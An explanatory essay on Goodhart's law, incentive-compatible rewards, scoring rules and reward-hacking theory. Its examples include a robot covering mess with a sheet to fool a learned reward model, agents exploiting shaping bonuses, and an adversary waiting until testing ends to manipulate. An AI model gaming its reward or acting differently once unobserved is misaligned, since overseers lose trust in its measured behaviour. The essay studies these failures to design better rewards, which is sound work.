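# Which Goodhart failures an incentive-compatible reward removes and which it leaves

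## The four Goodhart effects and what incentive compatibility promises

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once someone turns it into a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The problem affects exam scores in schools. It also affects the rewards used to train AI systems, because reinforcement learning (training that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned reward) puts steady pressure on the number the designer chose.

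Economists have a standard remedy for one version of the problem, which is to design the reward so that the response that gets the highest reward is also the one the designer wants. Such a reward is called incentive compatible. There are proofs that particular rewards have this property for a few tasks, such as selling an item to the person who values it most or getting a forecaster to state an honest probability. Goodhart's law covers several kinds of failure, and whether such a proof rules one out depends on the kind of failure and on what the proof assumes.

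### Four ways for a measure to fail

The goal, G, is what the designer wants, and the proxy, M, is the measured quantity that the designer rewards in its place. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed in 2017 that proxies fail through at least four mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) then gave each mechanism a simple model in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. The "regulator", their word for whoever is optimizing, cannot observe G and so keeps only states of the world in which M exceeds some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimization makes the statistical relationship between M and G collapse.

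In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus random noise, M = G + noise, so selecting for high M also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a team that drafts basketball players on height alone. Because height correlates with ability, the recruits are better than average, but they are worse than their height would suggest. Suppose the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and have variances of 3 and 1. A candidate with a proxy value of 8 then has an expected goal value of 6 and expected noise of 2.

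A regulator who knows how the noise behaves can correct for it with a Bayes estimate, which pulls each reading back towards typical values. Usually this only prevents disappointment, but sometimes it also changes the choice. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, the goal has variance 1 and the noise is either +10 or −10 with even odds. A reading of 11 then almost certainly means a true value of 1, while a reading of −8 means a true value of 2, so the option with the much lower reading is better. The correction often requires too much computation, and it is only as good as the assumed distribution.

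In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal over the range people have checked, but optimization pushes beyond that range. Either the regulator fitted too simple a curve to a relationship that bends, or the relationship changes past some point, as when the goal equals the proxy plus one constant below a boundary and the proxy plus a different constant above it. For example, a basketball scout who extrapolated from height would have expected Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 8 feet 11 inches, to be the greatest player in history, but Wadlow needed leg braces to walk. Selecting harder on the proxy can also make the goal value worse. If the goal and proxy are correlated and every possible state lies inside a circle around the average, the best of ten random draws by proxy value will probably have a good goal value too, but the best of a billion will lie at the edge of the circle,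 where the proxy is at its maximum and the goal is back at its average.

Causal Goodhart arises when the regulator acts on the world, but not when it merely picks among existing states that already have a high M. Carrying an umbrella does not cause rain, even though the two correlate. The regulator may intervene on a common cause of the proxy and the goal, on a link in the causal chain between them, or on the proxy itself, as when a teacher rewrites the grades. The effect can occur even if the regulator has no false beliefs. For example, a regulator with a correct model of wind speed can build so many windmills that the wind changes and the model no longer applies.

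Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the regulator's proxy is again the regulator's goal plus an error. The agent knows this and acts first, favouring states in which its own goal does well whenever the error is large. When the regulator then selects for a high proxy value, it also selects for large errors, and therefore for states that serve the agent's goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's better-known illustration is the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

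Demski and Garrabrant suggest that as optimization increases, regressional effects tend to appear first, followed by causal, extremal and then adversarial ones. If so, good behaviour under weak optimization is poor evidence of good behaviour under strong optimization. An adversary also has a reason to wait until testing is over, when manipulation benefits it most.

### Whether noise alone counts

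One critic of the taxonomy objected that regressional Goodhart is only measurement error. Height was an imperfect guide to basketball ability before teams drafted players by it, and it is equally imperfect among the very tall. A seven-foot player is still better on average than a shorter one. To the critic, this shows only that an imprecise measure gives imprecise results, which is too obvious to need a law. Manheim and Garrabrant take nearly the opposite view and call this effect the most fundamental of the four, because every inexact measure is subject to it.

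Later mathematical work supports the critic about basketball but goes against the critic in general. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study the case in which goal and noise both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the noise. As the threshold m rises, the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected items shrinks towards zero, roughly as 1/m, while their expected goal value keeps growing in proportion to m. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign because stricter selection still improves the expected result, even though the proxy gets worse at ranking the selected items.

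The outcome changes when the noise has heavy tails, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly so. *When Is Goodhart Catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) showed that if the noise is independent of the goal and its tail is sufficiently heavier, the expected goal falls back to the average of the unselected population as the threshold rises. With thin tails, the most likely way to reach a very high total is a fairly large goal value together with a fairly large error. With heavy tails, it is a single enormous value from whichever has the heavier tail, which here is the error. Noise alone can therefore cause this loss, without a change of regime or an adversary.

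Readers of that post raised two reasonable objections: returning to the starting average is not much of a catastrophe, and people usually worry about proxies whose errors depend on the situation, so independence is a strange assumption. Independent noise cannot push the expected goal below its starting average, but Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors go with small goal values, and selection drives the goal towards its minimum. Selection can also fail when errors have thin tails. In an example from the discussion under Thomas and Kwa's post, errors occur only among items of ordinary quality and vanish for the excellent ones. Nearly every extreme score then belongs to an ordinary item, and selecting harder never reaches the excellent ones.

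It therefore seems right to keep regressional Goodhart on the list and to check in each case how heavy-tailed the noise is. It also differs from the other effects in that its model contains no agent who responds to incentives, so it is not obvious how a better incentive could address it.

The same critic made a second point that matters more for rewards. Besides putting the maximum in the wrong place, so that bad behaviour earns the highest reward, a designer can put it in the right place and get the slopes wrong. Under a tax of 10% on incomes up to 100,000 and 15% on the whole of any higher income, someone who earns 100,000 keeps 90,000, while someone who earns 101,000 keeps 85,850. Earning more is still the way to become rich, but a person at the boundary has to reach about 105,900 before the extra work pays. In the critic's machine learning example, an agent was being trained to navigate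 a room. Penalties were common along the way, rewards were hard to reach, and leaving the room ended the episode at zero, so the agent learned to walk straight out. Incentive compatibility constrains only the maximum, so a reward can satisfy it and still disagree with the goal everywhere else.

### A sealed-bid auction

The idea comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that writes rules so that self-interested people produce a desired outcome. Its standard example is the auction that the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Each bidder submits one sealed bid for a single item. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through the cases for a bidder whose strongest rival bids 7:

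| True value | Own bid | Result | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 (honest) | wins, pays 7 | 3 |
| 10 | 12 | wins, pays 7 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 | loses | 0 |
| 5 | 5 (honest) | loses | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | wins, pays 7 | −2 |

No dishonest bid beats the honest one, and some do worse. The same holds for any numbers, because the bid determines only whether the bidder wins, not the price. The bidder wants to win exactly when the price is below the item's value, and bidding that value ensures this. Ausubel and Milgrom point out in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* that bidders also don't need to spend effort studying one another, since nothing they learned about a rival would change their best bid.

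This is dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, the strongest grade, in which honesty is best whatever the others do. In the weaker equilibrium grade, honesty is best only if the others are honest too. The weaker grade can arise from a first-price auction, in which the winner pays the winning bid. Bidding one's full value gains nothing even if one wins, so bidders bid less than their value. With two bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, each bids half their value in equilibrium.

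The auctioneer can instead shade the bids for the bidders, who report their values and have half of each report treated as a bid. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy. Suppose the rival always reports 0.6, which becomes a bid of 0.3. A bidder with a value of 0.8 who reports honestly wins, pays 0.4 and keeps 0.4. By reporting 0.61, the same bidder wins, pays 0.305 and keeps 0.495. The revelation principle is the general version of this method of building the players' strategies into the rules.

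Approximate incentive compatibility is weaker in another way, because an agent can gain by lying, though never by more than some small amount. Mechanisms learned from data lack the exact guarantee, as Garrido-Merchán notes, and are approximately incentive compatible at best. How much a small bound helps depends on the agent. A casual participant will not look for a gain of a tenth of a percent, but a training process that runs for millions of steps may well find it.

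Garrido-Merchán applies this vocabulary to machine learning by treating a reward function as a mechanism with one participant. Incentive compatibility then means that reward hacking, which is getting high reward through behaviour the designer did not intend, gains the model nothing. With a single agent, the dominant-strategy and equilibrium grades of incentive compatibility coincide, but they differ again once one model's reward depends on what other models do. The translation slightly overstates the guarantee, because the auction proof only compares bids with other bids, and reward hacking very often consists of doing something the designer had not listed as a possible move.

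### Paying for a probability

Forecasting has its own incentive-compatible payments, called strictly proper scoring rules. A forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports a probability r, which may differ from p. The payment depends on r and on whether the event happens. The scoring rule is strictly proper if the expected payment, calculated with p, is highest when r equals p and only then.

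Some natural-looking payments fail this test. Suppose the payment is 1 minus the distance between the report and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes 70% expects 0.58 from an honest report and 0.70 from a report of 100%. Unless their belief is exactly 50%, forecasters expect the most from reporting 0% or 100%, whichever is closer to what they believe.

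Squaring the distance repairs the flaw. The Brier score is (r − outcome)², lower is better, and its negative serves as a reward. Its expected value under the belief p is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term comes from the uncertainty of the event, and the forecaster cannot influence it. The other term is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only at r = p. With a belief of 70%, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21, a report of 90% has 0.25, and a report of 100% has 0.30. Other strictly proper rules, such as the logarithmic score, penalize misreports by different amounts. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) sets out the structure that all these rules share, in which every report other than the true belief has a positive expected penalty. Whether people report honestly under such a payment is a separate, experimental question.

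### What the proofs take for granted

Each of these proofs relies on the same assumptions about the agent, its environment and the record of its reward. If one of these assumptions fails, the proof no longer applies and some Goodhart effect may return. The pairings in this table are guesses that have to be tested on real rewards, and the results may differ for a bidder, a forecaster and a language model.

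| Assumption | Effect that may return when it fails |
|---|---|
| The agent maximizes its reward exactly | Extremal, below the maximum instead of beyond the familiar range; regressional, if the agent chooses by noisy estimates |
| The agent cares only about the reward | Adversarial |
| The model includes every action open to the agent | Adversarial |
| The agent acts alone | Adversarial, through a group |
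| The agent's acts change what the designer measures only as modelled | Causal |
| The environment is the one assumed | Extremal or regressional |
| The record of the reward is correct | Regressional for random errors; causal or adversarial for deliberate ones |

Exact maximization is hard for any learner. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a system may be safe if it maximizes some function perfectly but become less safe the more roughly it approximates the maximum. The Brier score can give a learner only a weak signal near the optimum. A forecaster who believes 70% and says 75% loses an average of 0.0025 per forecast, while the difference between the two reports' scores has a standard deviation of about 0.046. It takes roughly 1,300 resolved forecasts to distinguish the loss from noise at two standard errors. Honesty is the unique optimum, but a learner could spend a long time near it without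 being able to detect the difference.

Lovén and Tarkoma model an agent whose report earns a strictly proper score and also determines whether a principal lets it act, which the agent wants for its own sake. Suppose the score is the Brier score, permission is worth 0.04 on the same scale, and the principal approves every report of at least 80%. An agent whose belief is 60% lowers its expected score by (0.8 − 0.6)² if it reports 80%, which is exactly the 0.04 it gains from permission. Any agent with a belief between 60% and 80% therefore reports 80%.

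A principal who wants to approve exactly the agents above 60% can exploit this by setting the bar at 80%. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that such a bar sorts agents perfectly under every strictly proper score, as long as permission is not worth so much that every agent would find it worthwhile to exaggerate. Many of the reported probabilities are still false. The case is partly causal as well as adversarial, because the principal's own use of the report broke its link with belief.

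Unlisted actions do the most damage in the version of Vickrey's auction for several items, where each winner pays the loss that their presence causes the other bidders. Honest bidding is still a dominant strategy. In one of Ausubel and Milgrom's examples, two broadcasting licences are for sale. One bidder will pay $2 billion for the pair and nothing for a single licence. A competitor values each licence at $0.5 billion, so it should lose. But if it enters under two names and each name bids $2 billion for one licence, both names win. Removing either name would leave the other bidders no better off, so each pays nothing. The proof that honest bidding is dominant remains correct because it only compares true and false reports from one bidder under one name.

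Two separate firms with the same low values could reach the same result by colluding, which violates the assumption that each acts alone. In these examples, neither the false names nor the collusion would be profitable if the rival bidder were willing to take one licence for $1 billion.

Even the single-item second-price auction is open to collusion. Suppose three bidders value an item at 10, 8 and 3. If the bidder at 8 agrees to stay away, the price drops from 8 to 3, and the two can share the saving. The agreement is easy to keep because the bidder at 10 still bids 10, so the partner would have to pay 10 for an item they value at 8 to win. The winner can bid that high without paying more because the price doesn't depend on their own bid. This rule makes honest bidding dominant, but it also helps sustain the collusion. Marshall and Marx (2006), in *Bidder collusion*, show that a cartel with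 no control over its members' bids can eliminate competition among them at second-price auctions but not at first-price ones.

An agent who can influence the measured event can also improve its score by changing the event. A forecaster who honestly reports a 70% probability expects a Brier score of 0.21. If the same forecaster can make the event happen, they can report 100% and score zero, the best possible score. The forecast is then accurate and the payment correct, but the designer has rewarded the forecaster for interfering with the event instead of for providing information about it.

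The environment can also differ from the assumed one without anyone misbehaving. Vickrey assumed that bidders know what the item is worth to them. Companies bidding for an oil field have only estimates, and the highest estimate is likely to be too high, so a company that bids its estimate will tend to win the fields it has overvalued. This is called the winner's curse, and it is a form of regressional Goodhart that occurs even when the auction's payment rule works as designed.

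Finally, whoever calculates the payment may have interests too. Akbarpour and Li (2020) observe that the auctioneer in a second-price auction can profit by overstating the second-highest bid. If the top two bids are 10 and 7, the auctioneer can announce a price of 9.50, and a winner who never sees the other bids cannot tell. Honest bidding is no longer the best policy for bidders who expect this, so they have reason to bid below their true values.

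In machine learning, the agent itself may corrupt the record. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) separates two regimes. In the Goodhart regime, the evaluation stays fixed and the agent shifts effort from unmeasured qualities to measured ones. Measuring more can help there. In the Campbell regime, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, the agent spends some of its effort on output that is harder to evaluate, which reduces how much the evaluation effectively covers. The paper presents its results on the second regime as conjectures because they need stronger assumptions than its theorems do.

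## A cleaning robot whose reward is right only at the best policy

A household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values these clean rooms at 1, 1.5 and 3, but pays the robot 1 for each room it cleans. The owner's valuation is the goal and the room count is the proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use this robot to show how a sensible simplification can go wrong. There are eight possible plans:

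| Rooms cleaned | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| attic | 1 | 1 |
| bedroom | 1 | 1.5 |
| kitchen | 1 | 3 |
| attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 |
| attic and kitchen | 2 | 4 |
| bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 4.5 |
| all three | 3 | 5.5 |

Both columns are highest when the robot cleans everything, so the reward is incentive compatible. The proxy puts only one of the 28 pairs of plans in the wrong order. Switching from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning the attic and bedroom raises the proxy from 1 to 2 but lowers the true value from 3 to 2.5. This error is harmless as long as the robot can clean the whole house, because cleaning everything beats both plans.

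Now suppose the kitchen takes two hours and the other two rooms take one hour each. With four hours, the robot cleans the whole house, as intended. With three hours, it can clean any two rooms. Every pair earns a reward of 2, although the true values run from 2.5 to 4.5, so the robot has no reason to pick the best pair. With two hours, it can clean either the kitchen or the other two rooms, and a robot that maximizes its reward cleans the other two. The owner then gets 2.5 instead of 3, and would still get 2.5 if the kitchen were worth 10.

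The reward function is unchanged, and the robot still maximizes it perfectly. The only change is that the robot can no longer carry out the best plan, so it chooses among plans where cleaning more rooms can produce less value. This is extremal Goodhart below the maximum, and it occurs here without noise or an adversary.

A robot can also fall short because its training is incomplete, and the result then depends on the path training takes. Adding a room to any plan raises both columns, so a learner that only adds rooms never makes the bad move, but one that swaps whole plans might. Skalse and colleagues assume nothing about the path, because modern training methods are hard to predict. They ask whether any improvement in the proxy could make the true value worse.

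### Hackable and unhackable pairs

Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average. Two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Otherwise the pair is unhackable. An unhackable proxy may still rank two policies equally when the goal ranks one above the other. Unlike incentive compatibility, unhackability concerns every pair of policies.

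Some simplifications pass this test. If the kitchen were worth 2 instead of 3, the attic and bedroom together would be worth more than the kitchen, and the room count would be unhackable over the eight plans. Leaving out a room can also be safe. If all three rooms are worth 1, a proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which are together worth twice as much. Roughly, the details a designer leaves out must not together outweigh any detail the designer keeps.

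These safe cases disappear once the robot can randomize. Suppose the kitchen is again worth 2. Cleaning only the kitchen every day earns a proxy reward of 1 per day and has a true value of 2. Cleaning the attic every day and the kitchen on 40% of days raises the proxy reward to 1.4 but lowers the true value to 1.8.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens. Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and the set of all stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. If two rewards are unhackable on this set, then either they put all the policies in the same order (they are "equivalent") or at least one of them gives every policy the same expected total (it is "trivial"). Their abstract mentions only the exception for constant rewards, but the theorem allows both. A nontrivial proxy that is unhackable on this set must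 therefore order all the policies as the goal does.

The proof relies on the fact that expected reward is linear in visit counts. A policy's visit count F(s, a) is the number of times it can expect to take action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The expected total is then

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a),

summed over all states and actions. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. A reward is a direction in that space, and J measures how far along that direction the point lies. If two rewards point in different directions, there is always some step that goes forward along one and backward along the other. A set that contains a policy and every slight variation of its action probabilities has room for that step. Two informative rewards can therefore be unhackable only if they point the same way, apart from differences that no policy can affect.

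A finite list of policies may not include the step, which is why the room count could pass when the robot had only eight plans. Skalse and colleagues show that on a finite list, every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition, missing from the original statement, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, two non-trivial rewards either rank them the same way, which makes the rewards equivalent, or rank them in opposite ways, which makes them hackable.

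### Why nearly optimal policies do not escape

The theorem still applies if training discards bad policies and leaves only good ones to compare. Skalse and colleagues show in a corollary that it holds for the policies within any margin ε of the best, however small, and for policies that are almost deterministic. Both sets still contain a policy together with all its slight variations. In the original example, where the kitchen is worth 3, a robot that skips the kitchen 4% of the time earns 2.96 and produces 5.38. One that skips the attic 5% of the time earns slightly less, 2.95, but produces 5.45.

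The corollary covers only the order of policies, not how much true value is lost. The loss here is small, as it must be for an incentive-compatible reward. Every policy's visit counts are a weighted average of those of deterministic policies, so no policy can lose more true value per unit of lost proxy than the worst deterministic one. For the robot, the worst case is the attic and bedroom, which gives up 1 of proxy and 3 of true value, so a robot within 0.1 of the highest possible proxy reward is within 0.3 of the highest true value.

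The same argument works in any finite environment where every policy that maximizes the proxy also maximizes the goal. The ratio can be very large, though, if the proxy is nearly flat around its peak, as the Brier score is. Incentive compatibility therefore gives some protection against imperfect training even when the pair is hackable. It doesn't protect the robot with two hours, because that robot can no longer follow the plan that made the reward correct.

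### Adding rewards without changing the order

The theorem's exception for equivalent rewards has a practical use. Designers often add smaller rewards along the way because the final reward is too rare to learn from, and these additions can change which behaviour is best. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

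In a lecture on the standard remedy, Klassen (2016) simplifies the problem to a few states in a row. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each move toward the goal gives a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore gives a total of 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 from each round trip and can repeat it without limit.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, provide the remedy, potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

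γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. In Klassen's example there is no discounting, so γ is 1. If the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step forward gains 3 and a step back loses 3, and the bonuses around any loop add up to zero. In general the potentials of intermediate states cancel, and every policy's value from a starting state s changes by the same amount, −Φ(s). The whole ordering of policies survives, including the ordering of the bad ones.

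Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive constant, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. Designers who know more about their environment can sometimes make other changes without causing this problem.

Shaping can correct slopes like those that taught the agent in the previous section to walk out of the room. The ideal potential of a state is the highest total reward obtainable from it. With that potential, the best action in each state has an expected value of zero and every other action has a negative expected value, so a learner doesn't need to look ahead. Designers have to estimate this potential. In one grid-world experiment where moves succeeded 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues estimated it as the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

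The protection extends to some agents that do not fully optimize. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that potential-based shaping leaves a Boltzmann-rational policy unchanged. Such a policy takes better actions more often, but not always. Replacing the true values with a room count does change the policy. A Boltzmann-rational robot rewarded for each room it cleans might clean each room 73% of the time, for a true value of about 4.0. At the same level of randomness, a robot rewarded according to the true values would clean the kitchen 95% of the time and produce about 4.8. Adding shaping to the room count could not close this gap, because shaping preserves the reward's ordering of policies, including its mistakes.

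### Stopping before the true value falls

If the best policy under the proxy may be wrong, another option is to optimize less. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the geometry of visit counts to work out when to stop. The achievable visit counts form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Training moves the visit counts in the proxy's direction until they reach a face, then along that face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, even if that lowers the true value.

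The robot with two hours does this. Its policy is described by the fraction of days on which it cleans each room, and training starts from an idle robot. At first all three fractions rise together, until the robot cleans the kitchen on half the days and the small rooms on the other half. This policy has a proxy value of 1.5 per day and a true value of 2.75. The robot has no spare time left, so it can raise the proxy value only by replacing kitchen days with small-room days. Training ends with a proxy value of 2 and a true value of 2.5.

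Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule needs an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The rule stops training when the next step would make an angle of more than 90° − θ with the proxy, because that step would lower some reward within θ of the proxy. For the robot, the angle between the proxy and the true reward is about 25°, so the limit is 65°. Giving up kitchen days means moving at about 71°, which exceeds the limit, so the rule stops training at 2.75.

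The bound has to be valid, because a designer who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 15° would set the limit at 75° and let the true value fall. The rule can also stop training too early. If the kitchen were worth only 2, further training would raise the true value from 2.25 to 2.5, but a designer who knew only that the angle was at most 25° would have to stop anyway. Even with the kitchen worth 3, the rule does not lead to the best plan, which is to clean the kitchen every day.

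Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule in small simulated environments: grids, grids with a cliff, random environments and branching trees. They generated pairs of random rewards, blended each pair to make proxies at various distances from the true reward, and trained on the proxies at increasing strength. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. With the stopping rule it never fell, but the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. Losses tended to be smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The researchers could calculate the angle between the two rewards because they had constructed both, but a designer who doesn't know the true reward has to estimate that angle.

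In the environment an incentive-compatible reward was designed for, complete optimization leads to the intended behaviour, so stopping early only loses part of the value. Early stopping becomes useful when a change, such as a shorter working day, moves the optimum.

### A learned copy of a correct reward

The correct reward is often a person's judgement, which is impractical to collect millions of times during training. Developers therefore train a second model to imitate that judgement, and optimize against the copy. The intended behaviour might be optimal under people's judgements but not under the copy, even if the copy is very accurate on average.

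Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the damage for language models trained on human preferences. Let L be the copy's mean squared error on its training data. The difference between a policy's average score under the copy and under the true reward is then at most

C × √L.

The factor C measures how far the policy's behaviour has moved from the training data. It is the square root of the average squared ratio of an output's frequency under the policy to its frequency in the data, with the average taken over the data. If the two distributions are identical, C is 1.

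Suppose a model scores photographs of the kitchen, giving 1 for clean and 0 for dirty. Its only mistake is to score the kitchen as clean when a sheet covers the mess. Such photographs make up one in 10,000 of its training data, so its mean squared error is 0.0001, √L is 0.01, and it would do extremely well on any ordinary test. If a robot learns to throw a sheet over the mess every time, all the photographs of its work are of this kind. C is then 100 and the bound is 1. The actual error is also 1, since every photograph scores 1 and should score 0. If the training data contained no such photographs, C would be infinite and there would be no guarantee.

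Optimization makes this outcome more likely than it would be by chance, because training selects for high scores, and some high scores come from errors that overrate something. An average over the training data cannot show whether such errors exist where the data is sparse. This is another case of extremal Goodhart. The original reward may be incentive compatible, but that does not guarantee that the copy is.

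Developers can ask people to judge new behaviour as it appears and retrain the copy, which helps if the first instance does little harm. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proposes choosing the examples for people to judge in advance. Its bound on the loss depends on how accurate the corrected copy is on those examples. It also depends on how well the examples cover the policies between the one that training on the copy would produce and the one that training on the true reward would. Nobody knows the true reward beforehand, so the examples have to cover a whole class of possible rewards.

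### Whether unhackability asks too much

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". It counts any disagreement, including over behaviour with a low proxy value and a high true value, which training would rarely find. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward would undervalue that. They also point out that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking, and suggest ignoring disagreements below some size. A tolerance of 0.5 would be enough to declare the room count safe across the cleaning robot's eight plans.

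*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops a tolerance for a related problem, in which the reward is correct but the agent plans with a wrong model of its environment. Exact agreement between the wrong model and the true one is again impossible on large policy sets unless both order the policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. But suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's probabilities are off by at most δ for any action. If the agent's effective planning horizon is shorter than √(ε/δ) steps, no policy can beat another by more than ε under one model and lose to it by more than ε under the other. With a tolerance ε of 1 and an error δ of 1%, the limit on the horizon is 10 steps. Raising the limit to 100 steps would require an error of 0.01%.

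*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) replaces the definition. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and requires only that the proxy and true reward correlate over the situations this policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy had. If the robot's base policy is to alternate between the kitchen and the two small rooms, its average true value is 2.75. Optimizing the proxy lowers this to 2.5 with two hours, which counts as hacking, but raises it to 5.5 with four hours, which does not. This fits the ordinary meaning of reward hacking better than calling both cases hackable.

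Laidlaw and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the change in true reward, which rises with the gain in proxy reward and falls as the policy's visit counts move away from those of the base policy. They tested a penalty based on this result in four simulations, and a version of it on a language model. In a simulator of blood glucose control, where the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin, the true reward (in thousands) was −72.6 under the base policy and −599 after unrestricted optimization. The penalty commonly used for language models, which compares action probabilities instead of visit counts, gave −73.4, and the visit-count penalty gave −47.6. Comparing doses misses the dangerous glucose levels that small changes in each dose can add up to.

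Later work has built on this definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a method for correcting a proxy with feedback and proves that the policy that maximizes the corrected proxy does at least as well as the reference policy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that comparisons with the best possible result cannot separate a disappointing outcome from a disastrous one. They propose comparing an agent's results with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. By that standard the robot with two hours is beneficial, since a house with a clean attic and bedroom is better than an uncleaned one.

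The objection to unhackability is therefore right about what most designers need. But the weaker guarantees hold only with a short planning horizon, a policy close to familiar behaviour, or feedback on the behaviour that training produces. Stronger optimization tends to make these conditions harder to meet, whereas an unhackable reward would need none of them.

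## Paying people for honest probabilities

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who wants as much money as possible on average does best by reporting their honest probability. Most people also dislike risk, so the proof doesn't apply to them. Suppose an experimenter pays $8 × (1 − Brier score) for a forecast of an event that the forecaster thinks is 80% likely. An honest report pays $7.68 if the event happens and $2.88 if it doesn't, or $6.72 on average. A report of 50% pays $6 either way. Some people would give up the 72 cents for certainty, and others would report something between 50% and 80%. Someone whose satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment does best by reporting about 74%.

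Experimenters found that reports bunched towards 50%. Many blamed risk aversion and looked for a payment that would elicit honest reports whatever a person's attitude to risk.

### A prize instead of a payment

Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, fixed the prize and let the report affect only the chance of winning it. In the version for probabilities, the forecaster wins if the squared error of the report is smaller than a random number between 0 and 1. A report of q therefore wins with chance 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it does not. For a forecaster who believes the event is 80% likely, the chances are:

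| Report | Chance if it happens | Chance if it does not | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% (honest) | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

For any belief p, the overall chance of winning is 1 minus the expected Brier score, or

1 − p(1 − p) − (p − q)².

As with the Brier score, the best report is q = p. Risk aversion no longer matters, because there are only two possible results. If winning is worth u₁ to the forecaster and losing is worth u₀, the expected value of a report is u₀ plus the chance of winning times (u₁ − u₀). Anyone who prefers winning to losing therefore does best by reporting p, which gives the highest chance of winning.

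This argument still assumes that people combine their uncertainty about the event with the random draw into a single chance of winning. Healy (2026) proves in the lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods* that the rule needs this assumption. Someone who does not combine the two would do better to misreport under some rescaled version of the rule.

In early experiments, reported in the published version, *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, people's reports were closer to the true probability than under the Brier payment. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, found the same result in a near replication that gave each rule to a different group of people.

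### The low cost of a false report

Someone who believes the probability is p but reports q lowers their chance of winning by (p − q)², which is very small when q is close to p. If they believe 80% and report 70%, their chance of winning falls only from 84% to 83%. With an $8 prize, that costs them 8 cents on average.

The formula also means that a person whose chance of winning is within ε of the best possible can be √ε away from the truth. A shortfall of one percentage point allows an error of ten points, and a shortfall of a hundredth of a point still allows an error of one point. Any reward with a smooth, rounded peak behaves similarly. The ratio of error to lost reward has no upper limit under such a reward, whereas it does under the cleaning robot's room count.

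Raising the prize reduces the error slowly, because halving it takes four times the money. Someone who ignores differences of up to 8 cents can be 10 percentage points off with an $8 prize and 5 points off with a $32 prize.

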